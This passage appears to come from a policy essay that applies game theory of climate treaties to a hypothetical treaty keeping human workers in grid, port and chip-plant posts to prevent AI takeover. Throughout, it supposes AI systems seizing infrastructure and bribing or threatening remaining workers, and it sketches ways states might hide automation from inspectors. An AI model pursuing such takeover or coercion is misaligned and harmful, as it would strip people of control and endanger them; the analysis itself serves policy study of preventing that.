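| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

Behaviour changed where the theory predicted, between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the 140 to 160 version, no group had any chance, because even the largest group contribution was 139 chips.

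Other experiments find a weaker effect, or one that depends on the rules. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) had groups of six play over ten rounds, so players could see what the others contributed. Every group reached the threshold when it was known, and uncertainty generally reduced contributions. Contributions were especially low and erratic when players didn't know the odds of each possible threshold. Governments thinking about AI takeover are in that position, since nobody can tell them the odds of each possible point of danger.

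The effect of doubt also depends on how contributions combine. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* compares two games, one in which contributions add up and one that follows the weakest-link rule. Doubt about the threshold didn't affect contributions when they added up, contrary to the Magdeburg results, but it was particularly damaging under the weakest-link rule. Non-binding pledges improved the chances of success in both games, especially the weakest-link one.

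### Do warnings help?

Climate scientists hope to detect a tipping point before the world reaches it. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach one. If a warning like this came in time, it could reduce doubt about where the tipping point is enough for countries to coordinate.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tried this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone in it lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through the game, a surprise announcement narrowed that range for some of them.

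Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% contributed at least $120, compared with 30% of those that neither knew it nor received a warning. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 raised the share only to 40%. Narrowing the range to $108–132 raised it to 70%, although with ten groups in each version the improvement could have been chance. Even with the narrower range, most groups aimed for the middle and accepted roughly even odds of disaster, though another $2 from each player would have made the average group safe.

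A warning can also reveal that the threshold is higher than people expected. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) reports a later experiment with 750 adults, recruited online and put in groups of five. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They contributed much more after the warning, but only 28% and 36% of them, respectively, reached 150. Of the groups that faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start, 28% reached 150.

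The most discouraging result came from groups that knew the threshold from the beginning. All of them succeeded when they needed 100 tokens, half of everything they had, but only 64% did when they needed 150. Knowing the threshold may not be enough if staying on the safe side requires a very large sacrifice. That is a reason for the parties to an automation treaty to agree on a limit early, before machines make it expensive to keep people in their posts.

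### Could anything mark the line for automation?

No one has published an estimate of how many countries could automate their infrastructure before AI systems could do without people. Governments might try to get one from evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do. For example, engineers could keep people out of a small power station and see how long AI systems kept it running. A failure would show that the station still needed people, while a success would be a warning. But success at one plant would not show whether AI systems could run a world economy without people, which governments would need to know for the treaty.

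Even a fairly good estimate might be too vague to deter states from automating. Suppose each of the ten states has 10 million people in human posts, and AI systems could take over once the number of remaining workers fell below some threshold, leaving few enough to bribe or threaten. Suppose also that experts agree the threshold is below 40 million but consider every number below that equally likely. The jump could then come with the seventh, eighth, ninth or tenth state to automate. Each of these four would gain 2 from automating and do itself an expected harm of 1, so all ten states would automate. To deter them, the experts would have to narrow the range to a width of less than about 20 million. Cotra's and Lee's estimates of when AI could sustain itself differ by decades, so experts seem far from such precision.

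The danger line would also move, unlike the threshold for melting the polar ice sheets. AI systems would probably get better at managing and persuading workers, and the number of people they could control would grow. A three-year-old estimate might therefore put the danger too far away, and a new estimate would be the same kind of surprise that Hurlstone and colleagues gave their players.

Governments could learn things about the threshold from incidents that they can't learn from tests. If AI systems tried and failed to seize a country's grid, for example, that would rule out some of the possible thresholds, because the current number of human posts had been enough to stop them. Governments would learn the exact threshold only from an attempt that succeeded. A failed attempt might also encourage states to automate up to the level they now believed was safe.

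That leaves a line drawn by law. A treaty could, for example, ban countries from running a national grid control room without people in it. But governments would know that the rule doesn't determine where the danger starts. In 2009 the Copenhagen Accord named 2°C as the limit for global warming, and a year later negotiators in Cancún were already considering 1.5°C. Barrett and Dannenberg note that countries' pledges under the accord virtually guaranteed that warming would exceed even 2°C. They suggest that negotiators wanted science to supply the threshold because nobody would have found a political one credible.

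A legal line could still help if the states were already in an assurance game, because they would then need only to agree on what counts as restraint. It helps if the line is simple. When ten players needed 150 chips to be safe, an equal share was 15 each, and 74% of the students pledged exactly that. When they needed 155, whole chips could not be split equally, and only 53% made the most common pledge. A rule that nobody automates the control room is closer to the 150-chip case than a rule that lets three states in ten do it.

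In a prisoners' dilemma, a legal limit doesn't change behavior unless exceeding it has consequences. Barrett jokes that the climate problem would be solved if someone built a Doomsday Machine that set off a catastrophe at a chosen concentration of greenhouse gases. States that wanted to limit automation would need a less drastic consequence for exceeding the limit.

### From students to states

It is hard to say how much of this applies to governments. The students risked €15 and knew the odds from the wheel. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether the thresholds and budgets in their games correspond to the real ones for climate. There is even less evidence about the real ones for automation.

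The games were easier than an automation treaty in one important way. A student who kept a chip gained only its price and took nothing else from the other players, whereas a state that automates also takes business from its rivals. None of these games had anything like r, so states in a treaty on ports or semiconductor plants could probably tolerate less doubt than the students could. In a treaty on waterworks, they may be able to tolerate about as much.

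In other ways the games were harder than real negotiations. The Magdeburg students could exchange only two numbers before making a single choice, whereas governments can negotiate for years, inspect each other's control rooms and change course. Hurlstone and colleagues find that repetition helps. In their ten-round game, groups with a very wide range of possible thresholds had a 42% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with almost no chance in the one-round game, though they caution that the two experiments differ in other ways.

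The successful groups may be the least reliable guide to what states would do. In the 2012 experiment, two of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the loss still failed. In both, a single student had contributed far less than promised. A treaty among 190 governments would have many more chances to include such a player.

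## How many states would stay in a treaty

When risk grows in equal steps, each of the ten states automates if it decides alone. A treaty could still help, because its members decide together and take into account the harm they do to each other. In the standard three-stage model described earlier, a state that leaves faces no fine. It loses only the benefit of any limits on automation that the remaining members drop after it leaves.

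### Three countries out of ten

FAO's chapter works through an example of Barrett's, using the ten polluting countries introduced earlier. A country outside the treaty cuts its pollution by 40 units. Each member cuts 40 units for every country in the treaty, so each cuts 80 in a treaty of two and 120 in a treaty of three.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
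| None | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A member decides whether to leave by comparing its payoff with what an outsider would get if the treaty had one member fewer. In a treaty of four, a member gets 5,600 but would get 6,200 by leaving, so it leaves. In a treaty of three, it gets 4,600 either way. Barrett assumes that a country joins when it is indifferent, so three countries sign. Total benefit is then 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. The treaty achieves about 12% of the improvement that full cooperation would bring over no treaty.

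If one of three members leaves, the remaining two cut 80 units each instead of 120. That response is credible because it is in their interest, but it is too weak to hold a large treaty together. If one of ten members left, the other nine would still cut 360 units each, and the leaver's payoff would rise from 20,000 to 32,600. Harstad (2023), in *International Climate Action*, calls a treaty with three members the "standard" result.

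### Five states out of ten

The automation version derived here is new. Let z be the number of states that keep their human posts, and measure every payoff from the outcome in which all ten automate. Under the equal-steps rule, the payoff function from earlier reduces to two lines:

- A state that automates gets Bz.
- A state that keeps its posts gets Bz − C.

Here B = H/N + r/(N−1) and C = g + rN/(N−1), where N is the number of states.

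B is what every state gains when one more state keeps its posts. In the example it is 0.51, with 0.4 from lower risk and 0.11 from business won back from that state. C is what a state gives up by keeping its own posts. It is 2.11, slightly more than g + r, because Bz also includes business the state would win back from itself, and C has to cancel that.

These payoffs have the same form as a model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997). A group of k members gains by keeping its posts only if Bk is more than C, so k must be more than C/B. Barrett proves that the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above C/B. In the example C/B is 4.13, so five states join.

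With five members, each member is 0.44 better off than under full automation. If one left, the other four would each be 0.07 worse off than under full automation if they kept to the treaty, so they would automate too. The state that left would then gain nothing, so it stays. An outsider gains 2.56 and would gain only 0.96 as a sixth member, so it stays out. Each state that keeps its posts adds 3 to the world's total, because it gives up 1 in efficiency and saves each of the ten states 0.4. Five members therefore produce a total gain of 15, compared with 30 if all ten states joined.

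An outsider gains almost six times as much as a member, so every state would prefer to be an outsider. Barrett points out that the prisoners' dilemma over what to do has become a game of chicken over whether to join. If the states decide one after another, the first five refuse and the last five have to sign. Governments might therefore compete to be the first to rule out joining.

Another possible outcome is no working treaty. Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, note that in games of this kind, so few countries may sign that none acts, and one more signature wouldn't change that. In the ten-state example, the signatories would all automate whether there were three or four of them, so an outsider gains nothing by becoming the fourth.

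### Why greater fear gives a smaller treaty

If the expected harm doubles to H = 8, C/B falls to 2.3 and only three states join. A member stays only while its departure would make the others give up restraint, and states that expect more harm will continue with fewer members. Joint restraint is now worthwhile for a group of three, so any member of a five-state treaty can leave knowing that the other four will carry on.

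| Expected harm (H) | Members | Gain secured | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 8 | 3 | 21 | 70 |
| 16 | 2 | 30 | 150 |

The gain secured rises with H, but much more slowly than the gain missed. Barrett finds that the same inverse link holds in general, so that the world's 200 or so countries can all sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. In one of his examples, all 150 countries sign, and each bears a cost of 149 to receive a benefit of 150.

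*Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, by Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which members choose their pollution before outsiders do. Large coalitions are stable when cutting pollution is cheap, but then countries would make nearly the same cuts without a treaty.

Rivalry increases the number of states that join the treaty. With r = 0, C/B is 2.5, so three states join and secure 9 of the possible 30. With r = 1, five join and secure 15. Members lose business to outsiders, and a smaller group faces more outsiders, so it takes a larger group to make restraint worthwhile, and each member of that group is indispensable. But rivalry also makes the treaty harder to start, because five states must join before it is useful, instead of three. The earlier sections also showed how much rivalry adds to the trust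 that states need.

The five-member result is also sensitive to small changes in H. If H were 4.2 instead of 4, four members would keep the treaty going without the fifth, so the fifth could leave safely. No government knows H to within 5%. With 190 identical states and the same g, r and H, the formula gives 77 members. Each would be 0.02 better off than with no treaty, while each outsider would be 2.03 better off. If one member left, the other 76 would gain only 0.003 each by abandoning the treaty. Governments seem unlikely to do that for so little, and a member that doubted the others would do it would leave.

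### Does the answer depend on the cost curve?

Real environmental treaties have many more than three members. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* puts the average at 25 and says that more than three quarters have more than five. This may be partly because, as Barrett argues, many treaties require little beyond what their members would have done anyway. Other economists think the model is too pessimistic.

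Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, trace the pessimism to earlier papers' assumption that each extra unit of pollution reduction costs more than the last, by an amount that never shrinks. Under that assumption, a stable treaty has at most three members if each unit brings the same benefit and even outsiders find some reductions worthwhile. If the amount shrinks over some range, a treaty of any size can be stable, because the last country to join prompts all the other members to make much larger reductions, and it would lose that benefit by leaving.

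The ten-state example matches the simplest case in their paper, in which every unit costs the same up to a maximum and outsiders do nothing. They call it striking that membership in this case rises with the cost of cutting pollution. But a government could keep some human posts and automate others. If costs rose smoothly from the cheapest post to the most expensive, and if even outsiders kept the cheapest ones for their own benefit, the limit of three would apply to automation as well.

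More states can stay in a treaty if the posts fall into distinct groups. Karp and Simon imagine countries that can cut part of their emissions fairly cheaply by replacing coal with gas, and the rest at greater cost by replacing it with solar power. A small treaty whose members switch to gas is stable, and a larger one whose members switch to solar may be too.

Something similar can happen with infrastructure. We can split the example into two parts that add up to the same totals. Posts in water and electricity account for 1.5 of the expected harm and 0.2 of the efficiency loss. Posts in ports and chip plants account for the other 2.5 of the harm, 0.8 of the efficiency loss and all the rivalry. A treaty between two states that covers only water and electricity would then be stable, but so would a treaty among six that covers everything. If one of the six left, the other five would automate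 their ports and chip plants but keep their water and electricity workers. The state that left would get 0.75, compared with 0.96 as a member. Six members secure 18 of the possible 30, a little more than the five who join when the posts come as a single package.

Karp and Simon warn that small changes in the numbers can determine whether a large treaty is stable, and that is true here. They also mention laboratory experiments that moderately support the prediction of low participation in the simplest game.

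### Would the others really carry on?

The standard model assumes that when a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members adjust and continue. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, assume instead that the treaty collapses and every country acts alone. They look for agreements that no country or group of countries would gain by leaving if the treaty then collapsed. The set of these agreements, called the gamma core, includes treaties that all countries join.

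In the ten-state example, the number of states that would stay rises from five to ten, assuming the others would all automate if one left. If all ten belong, each gets 3. A state that left would get 4.6 if the other nine kept to the treaty, but nothing if they all automated, so it would stay.

The argument depends on whether the nine would do that. They would still get 2.49 each if they carried on and nothing if they gave up, so Barrett thinks they would carry on and the threat is not credible. Chander and Tulkens reply that farsighted countries would look past the immediate loss. If they broke up, the deserter would be worse off than before it left, and since it can foresee this, it would not leave. They argue that the standard model "legitimates" free-riding by having everybody else adjust to it. Chander's *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* supports this reply with a model in which coalitions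 can merge and split freely and care only about the final outcome. In that model, the remaining countries have reason to split up after a departure, and the only stable arrangement is for everyone to cooperate.

For automation, Barrett's view seems more plausible when the states are equal. Nine governments would have to replace their port and power crews with machines, and accept the full risk of takeover, to punish one government for leaving. If the punishment failed, they might not be able to rehire the crews. Chander and Tulkens themselves say that tolerating a small country's departure may be rational.

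Kováč and Schmidt suggest a milder response that the others might actually want to make. If a country stays away, the rest postpone the treaty and negotiate again in the next period. They do this because a binding long-term treaty without the missing country would lock in a poor result. A treaty of k members is then stable as long as k is at least C/B but less than

C/B + 1/(1 − δ)

where δ is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. In the ten-state example, all ten can join if δ is above 0.83. With a year between rounds, most governments are probably patient enough for that.

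But this result depends on what states expect. A treaty of five is also stable, and if states expect to end up with five, they have no reason to wait for ten. The model also allows only one long-term treaty, which states cannot join later. Nine states worried about AI takeover would more likely sign at once and let others join later, and then the tenth would have little reason to hurry. Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that such models are sensitive to small details of how countries negotiate.

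### Treaty length and the training of workers

In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2016), Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad argue that an apparent flaw in a treaty can lead to large coalitions. Countries can agree on emissions but not on how much each invests in clean technology. A country that has invested heavily can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will ask more of it at the next negotiation. Countries expect this, which economists call a hold-up problem, and invest little if the treaty is about to expire.

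According to Harstad's lecture notes, this gives members a credible response to a country that stays out. They expect it to join later, so they sign a short treaty while they wait. Investment falls during the short treaty, which hurts every country, including the one that stayed out. If a full set of countries joins, they sign a long treaty and investment recovers. When a treaty can also fix investment, members lose this response and very few countries join.

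An automation treaty could have a similar feature. The equivalent of clean technology might be training colleges for grid engineers, or port equipment designed for human operators. A state that paid for these could keep its posts more cheaply, and the other members might then ask it to keep more. If the parallel holds, the treaty should specify the posts and leave training to each state. Harstad also advises letting the final members choose how long the treaty lasts, instead of announcing its length before countries commit to joining.

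But Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) find that the mechanism works only when investment takes a long time to produce results. If countries can also buy a cheap technology that works quickly, the hold-up problem no longer matters and few countries join. Training is a slow investment for at least some jobs, since McKinsey's respondents said port engineers can take five years to train. Training crane drivers or harbour workers who need only a few months would not create the same hold-up problem.

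### Asking less of members

In the standard model, members of a treaty care about each other's welfare as much as their own. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, instead assume that each member gives the others' welfare a weight between 0 and 1. A weight near 1 represents a treaty like the Kyoto Protocol, which set targets through central bargaining, and a lower weight represents one like the Paris Agreement, in which countries choose their own commitments. In their model, treaties with lower weights attract more members and leave everyone better off, but don't last as long.

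The same idea applies to the ten-state example. With a weight of 0.5, a member keeps its posts only if there are at least eight members, so eight states join. With a weight of 0.35, all ten join and secure the whole gain of 30, because the members care so little about each other that if any one left, the other nine would stop keeping their posts.

That makes it hard to believe. If one of the ten left, the other nine could each gain 2.49 by agreeing to care a little more, and nothing in the model explains why they would refuse. Shortening the list of human posts would not be a substitute, because if the treaty covered half the posts, and these carried half the cost, rivalry and risk, B and C would both halve and five states would still join.

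### If two or three states matter most

The example's least realistic assumption is that all states are identical. Chander and Tulkens object that models with identical countries reduce the answer to the number of signatories. According to FAO's chapter, differences between countries make it easier to see how a treaty could form, because some gain more than others from joining, but there may then be several stable treaties.

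Suppose two powers have most of the world's AI capacity and chip production, and each would add 30% of the full takeover risk by automating. The other eight states would add 5% each. Everything else stays the same, with H = 4.

The two powers now form a stable treaty by themselves. Each gains 0.51, and if either left, the other would too. No small state keeps its posts, but the treaty removes 60% of the risk and secures 22 of the possible 30. This is more than five signatories achieved when all the states were equal.

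A third power makes this worse. If three powers would each add 25% of the risk, two of them would keep a treaty going without the third. The third therefore stays out, because it gets 2.22 outside the treaty and would get only 1.22 as a member. With two members, the treaty secures 18 of the possible 30.

Chander and Tulkens' argument is much stronger here than it was with ten equal states. The other two powers gain only 0.11 each if they carry on without the third. If they threatened to give up the treaty and this brought the third power in, they would gain 1.22 each. They would risk very little, so the third power has good reason to take the threat seriously.

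These examples assume that a country's share of the risk follows its share of AI and chips. That is a reasonable guess for chip plants, but less obvious for ports and waterworks, where a small country with careless operators could also be dangerous. Even if a treaty between two powers is stable, it remains unclear whether either would trust the other's inspections.

### Paying others to join

A state that gains too little from joining might join if the members paid it. In the example with ten equal states, a sixth member would give up 1.6 by joining. Its restraint would be worth 0.51 to each of the five existing members, or 2.56 in total. Each of them could pay it 0.32, which would cover its loss, and still come out ahead.

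The payment undermines the treaty. Before it, the treaty would have collapsed if any member left. Now, if one of the five stopped paying and automated, the other four could keep the sixth state in by paying 0.4 each, and they would still be very slightly better off than if everyone automated. The treaty would therefore survive, and the state that left would get 2.56 instead of 0.64. Payments can enlarge this treaty only if something else binds the paying states to it.

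Payments look more promising if the recipients are a few large powers. In the example with three, each would need about 1 to make staying in as attractive as leaving. If the seven small states split the total, each would pay 0.43 and still be 0.68 better off than with a treaty between only two powers. But if one small state refused to contribute, the other six would still gain by covering its share. FAO's chapter makes the same point about rich countries, which could pay tropical ones to protect their forests, but each rich country would like the others to pay.

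Chander and Tulkens propose a rule for sharing such costs. Each country is reimbursed for the cost of its own pollution cuts and contributes in proportion to the harm it suffers from pollution. They acknowledge that a country can lower its contribution by understating that harm. In an automation treaty, a state worried about the risks could do this by pretending to doubt them.

### Minimum-participation clauses

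Almost all environmental treaties come into force only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. An automation treaty could set its minimum at ten. In theory, this would prevent free-riding, because each state would know that there would be no treaty without its signature. It would prefer the payoff of 3 it gets if every state joins to the payoff of 0 it gets if none does.

A ten-state minimum is hard to enforce if nine states have ratified and the tenth refuses. The nine can let the treaty lapse and get nothing, or lower the minimum and get 2.49 each. They would surely lower it, and the tenth state knows that. The largest minimum that states would have no reason to lower is five, the number that would have joined without one.

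Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their minimum participation clause requires. He concludes that the clause usually coordinates countries and does little to deter free-riding. Coordination is still useful, because a state that filled its human posts while only two others did so would be 0.58 worse off than if everyone automated. If the treaty takes effect only once five states have joined, a state can sign early without running that risk.

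A minimum of ten states would be credible if the weakest-link rule held. If the tenth state automated, the other nine would gain no safety from keeping their posts, so they really would let the treaty lapse.

Free-riding may also keep states from agreeing to a partial treaty. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which players chose how many of them had to join for an agreement to take effect. This rule worked well when it required everyone to join, but when it would have let some free-ride, players often blocked the agreement. Governments may likewise reject a treaty in which five states pay for guards, pilots and engineers while five competitors automate and take their trade.

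## Gains from defecting and credible punishment

The three-stage model has no later rounds in which members could punish a state for leaving. But governments deal with each other year after year, so members could threaten to automate later if one of them automates now. Suppose all ten states have joined and the payoffs of the equal-steps example recur every year. Each state gets 3 a year more than it would if everyone automated. A state that automates alone gets 4.6 and leaves the other nine with 2.49 each. The others must threaten that state with a loss greater than the extra 1.6, and they must be willing to carry out the threat.

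### How much the future has to matter

Game theorists call the harshest threat the grim strategy. All ten states keep their posts until one automates, and from the next year they all automate forever. The cheat gets 4.6 once and nothing afterwards, whereas compliance would bring it 3 every year. If δ is the value today of receiving 1 next year, compliance is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating therefore fails to pay if

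3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4.6

which holds when δ is at least 0.35. Very few governments care so little about next year that they would cheat.

But the other states may take years to notice. If they take five, the cheat collects 4.6 five times, and the condition becomes δ⁵ ≥ 0.35. Next year's payoff must then be worth at least 81% of this year's:

| Years before the others respond | Value of next year's payoff needed (r = 1) | Without rivalry (r = 0) |
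|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 17% |
| 5 | 81% | 70% |
| 10 | 90% | 84% |
| 20 | 95% | 91% |

A figure of 90% corresponds to a discount rate of about 11% a year. A finance ministry would probably be patient enough for that, but a leader facing an election in two years might not be.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, allowed long delays. Its first commitment period lasted five years, and Fujita and Takashima (2016) note in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements* that the treaty's reporting rules would not have revealed a breach until two or three years after the period ended. A country that began to pollute too much in the first year would have had at least seven years before anyone could respond. In the ten-state example, a seven-year delay raises the requirement to 86%.

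How much a government values next year's payoff also depends on whether it expects the treaty to last. Suppose it would normally value that payoff at 95% of the same payoff this year, but sees a 10% chance that a takeover, a war or a new technology will have made the treaty pointless by then. The figure falls to about 86%, which is enough to make complying worthwhile if detection takes five years but not if it takes ten.

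Patience can also delay an agreement, as Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one, and several versions may each be better than none. The more they care about the future, the more they gain by holding out for the version they like best. A state with a large chip industry might want chip plants left off the list of human posts. If the list will bind it for thirty years, it may be willing to hold out for a few years, and everyone can go on automating in the meantime.

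### What delays detection

Nobody seems to have studied how to verify human posts, but ways to evade an inspection are easy to imagine. A port could keep its crane drivers in the control room while software steered the cranes, and inspectors who only counted staff would find nothing wrong. They would learn more from an unannounced drill in which they disconnected the software and asked the drivers to unload a ship.

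Remote control makes the deception easier, because a crane that takes commands over a network moves the same way whether a person or software sends them. Inspectors would have to examine the port's software and network records to tell the difference. A state could also store robots that can repair power lines and call them disaster-response equipment. As long as the robots stayed in the warehouse, it could argue that it had installed nothing.

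A state that secretly automates but keeps its crews for show still has to pay them, so it gains much less than 1.6 a year. But secret automation could add as much danger as open automation, because the AI systems would no longer need those crews. So a state may have little financial reason to automate secretly, but doing so could still defeat the treaty's purpose. A state might do it to prepare for leaving the treaty, or a company might install the software without telling its government.

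Random inspections can catch widespread cheating even if inspectors visit few sites. Aarne and Petrie (2025) calculate the odds for chip factories in *Part III*, the last of three reports on AI chips that could prove how their owners use them. If inspectors test one chip in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of testing at least one from a tampered batch of a thousand. The same reasoning applies to ports and power stations. If a state has to automate 50 sites to get the full gain, and inspectors visit a random 2% of its sites each year, they have a 64% chance each year of visiting at least one of the 50.

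If the yearly chance of being caught is p and the others respond with the grim strategy, cheating fails to pay when δ is at least

1.6/(1.6 + 3p)

If inspectors have a 64% chance of catching the cheat each year, δ has to be at least 0.46. But if they recognise only one in five of the hidden systems they visit, that chance falls to 18%, and δ has to be at least 0.75. Training inspectors to recognise a staged control room could matter as much as sending more of them.

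Inspectors could also use other sources of evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that states find hidden AI chips through spies, whistleblowers, records of power use and challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The plan relies on advanced AI needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips, whereas software that can run a crane is much easier to hide. But a treaty about jobs has many potential whistleblowers, since dismissed dockworkers have good reason to complain, though token staff who still draw wages have less.

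The draft agreement also includes a warning that verification could leak sensitive information, which may be the biggest obstacle for infrastructure. An inspector who knows how a country would restart its grid by hand also knows which people and switches an attacker should target first. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each major bloc station a permanent representative at factories making the security chips. Governments might accept foreign inspectors stationed permanently at a container port, but probably not in a grid control room. The drill would be a reasonable compromise, since an inspector could watch people run the equipment without learning how the software works.

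### Machines built in advance

The temptation to cheat also depends on what states have already built. *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, by Harstad, Lancia and Russo, models countries that repeatedly choose how much to pollute and what technology to invest in. The countries are too impatient for threats alone to secure full cooperation. The best they can do is to invest more than would otherwise be efficient in green technology, which replaces pollution, and less in brown technology, which makes polluting more rewarding. Harstad and colleagues find that such investment can reduce the need for long and costly punishments when outcomes are uncertain.

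For automation, robots that can repair a grid correspond to the brown technology, and training colleges for human crews correspond to the green technology. If the colleges cut the efficiency gain from automating from 1 to 0.5, the grim strategy would work at a δ of 0.24 instead of 0.35.

Existing machines have the opposite effect. A state that built an automated port before joining would save more by using it than a state that still had to buy the machines. If its efficiency gain were 2 instead of 1, it would comply only if δ were at least 0.57. It could also leave the treaty sooner.

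A state's capacity to automate the listed work could also grow under the treaty. The parties may automate any work that isn't on the list, so a state could fill its warehouses and factories with general-purpose robots. Years later it might need only new software to move them to the docks. If the treaty covered the listed posts but not the robots, it would become easier to abandon every year.

Members could also limit the robots. Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2021) find in *Prices vs. Quantities for Self-Enforcing Agreements* that an agreement has to regulate technology as well as emissions. This is hard to reconcile with Battaglini and Harstad's finding that a treaty attracts more members if it leaves investment to each country. Members might compromise by limiting robots that could fill human posts and letting each state decide how to train its workers, but neither model tests that combination.

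States can also invest too much in compliance. *Policies and Instruments for Self-Enforcing Treaties* (Russo, Harstad and Lancia) finds that when green technology is cheap, countries must limit their investment in it to keep future punishment credible. Similarly, if a state's human-run ports were as cheap as automated ones, it would have no reason to automate them, so nobody would believe its threat to do so in retaliation.

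Losing skilled crews could make automation hard to reverse. Installing a machine may take months, but if the old crew has retired and nobody has trained a new one, going back could take years. A state that cheated might then be unable to return to compliance even if it wanted to. If the states punishing it automate for a year and lose their own crews, a temporary punishment could become permanent. Members could reduce this problem by keeping crews in training while machines did the work, but they would lose much of the saving from automation.

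### How much the first defector gains

In Aarne and Petrie's model of an agreement on AI, two powers can keep to the agreement or race for a decisive technological lead. The agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning the race is worth W. If the race has a probability p of ending in catastrophe and the first to defect otherwise wins with probability q, defecting does not pay when

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

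If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement (W = 1.5) and racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe (p = 10%), the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning (q) is below 74%. A smaller advantage from the head start brings q closer to 50% and makes the agreement more stable. The result depends heavily on W, and the model treats losing the race as being as bad as catastrophe.

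This leads Aarne and Petrie to conclude that an agreement may be safer if chips only reported what they were doing than if they blocked forbidden work. A state that secretly learned to break the lock could pull ahead while its rivals' chips were still locked. With chips that only reported, the rivals could respond as soon as they saw the violation.

An automation treaty faces a similar choice. If members destroy their robots, one that secretly keeps some will have a long head start. If all ten keep robots on standby, the other nine can automate almost at once, and a cheat gains hardly anything. But AI systems could also use those robots, and the human posts would then protect nobody, even if every state kept them filled. It would be safer to keep robots scarce and accept a slower response, or to find a punishment that doesn't need robots.

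If a violation comes to light, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild trust. They also note that finding one secret data centre raises the question of how many others exist. Similarly, finding a port running without its crew would raise the question of how many of the country's power stations were also running without theirs.

### Why nine states would forgive

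Under the grim strategy, a single violation would require ten governments to give up 3 a year each, forever, even though they would all do better by returning to restraint. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can talk to each other will agree to start again. They call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the situations that can arise under it is worse for every player than another of them. The grim strategy fails this test because permanent automation is worse for every state than continued restraint.

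Barrett considers a milder plan called Getting Even. If a state automates for a year, it fills its posts again the next year while all the others automate. Then every state goes back to complying. In the ten-state example, the cheat gets 4.6 in the year it automates and −1.6 in the next, for a total of 3, compared with 6 if it had complied in both years.

The threat to punish a defector by automating is easy to believe when there are only two states, because automating alone is the punisher's best outcome in a prisoners' dilemma. If one of ten states defects, the other nine have to automate together to punish it, and each suffers from the other eight's automation.

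Barrett shows that Getting Even can support full cooperation among N states only if

N ≤ (b + c)/d

Here c is the cost of keeping one's own posts (formerly C). The benefit when one more state keeps its posts (formerly B) can now differ between states that automate (b) and states that keep their posts (d). In the ten-state example, b and d are both still 0.51 and c is 2.11. The right-hand side is then 5.13, so at most five states can sustain full cooperation.

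The condition compares what the punishers get by punishing with what they get by forgiving. Once the cheat has filled its posts again, nine punishers get 0.51 each from its restraint if they automate, and 3 each if they forgive it and keep their own posts. They will therefore forgive, and a state that expects forgiveness has no reason not to cheat.

A treaty with five members passes the test. Each member gets 0.44 a year when all five comply. While a repentant cheat is the only one with its posts filled, the other four get 0.51 each, so they have no reason to end the punishment early. The three-stage model also gave five members. Barrett proves that the two models always set the same limit when b equals d. When d is larger than b, the repeated game may support even fewer states.

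### Four punishers instead of nine

Perhaps nine states don't need to punish one. Froyn and Hovi (2008), in *A climate agreement with full participation*, propose that only some members respond to a violation while the rest continue to comply. A small enough group of punishers can do better than it would by forgiving, because it enjoys the restraint of everyone else. The group also has to be large enough to hurt the cheat. If b and d are equal, as they are here, the number of punishers, m, has to satisfy

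(c − b)/b < m ≤ c/b

In the ten-state example, m has to be more than 3.13 and no more than 4.13, so the answer is four:

| Number of punishers | Each punisher gets in the year of punishment | Cheat's total over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.07 |
| 4 | 3.07 | 5.56 |
| 5 | 2.56 | 5.04 |

Each state gets 3 a year by complying, or 6 over two years. If three states punish a cheat, the cheat still gets slightly more than 6. If five punish, they would do better by forgiving. If four punish, each gets 3.07, slightly more than it would get by forgiving, and the cheat gets 5.56, less than it would have got by complying.

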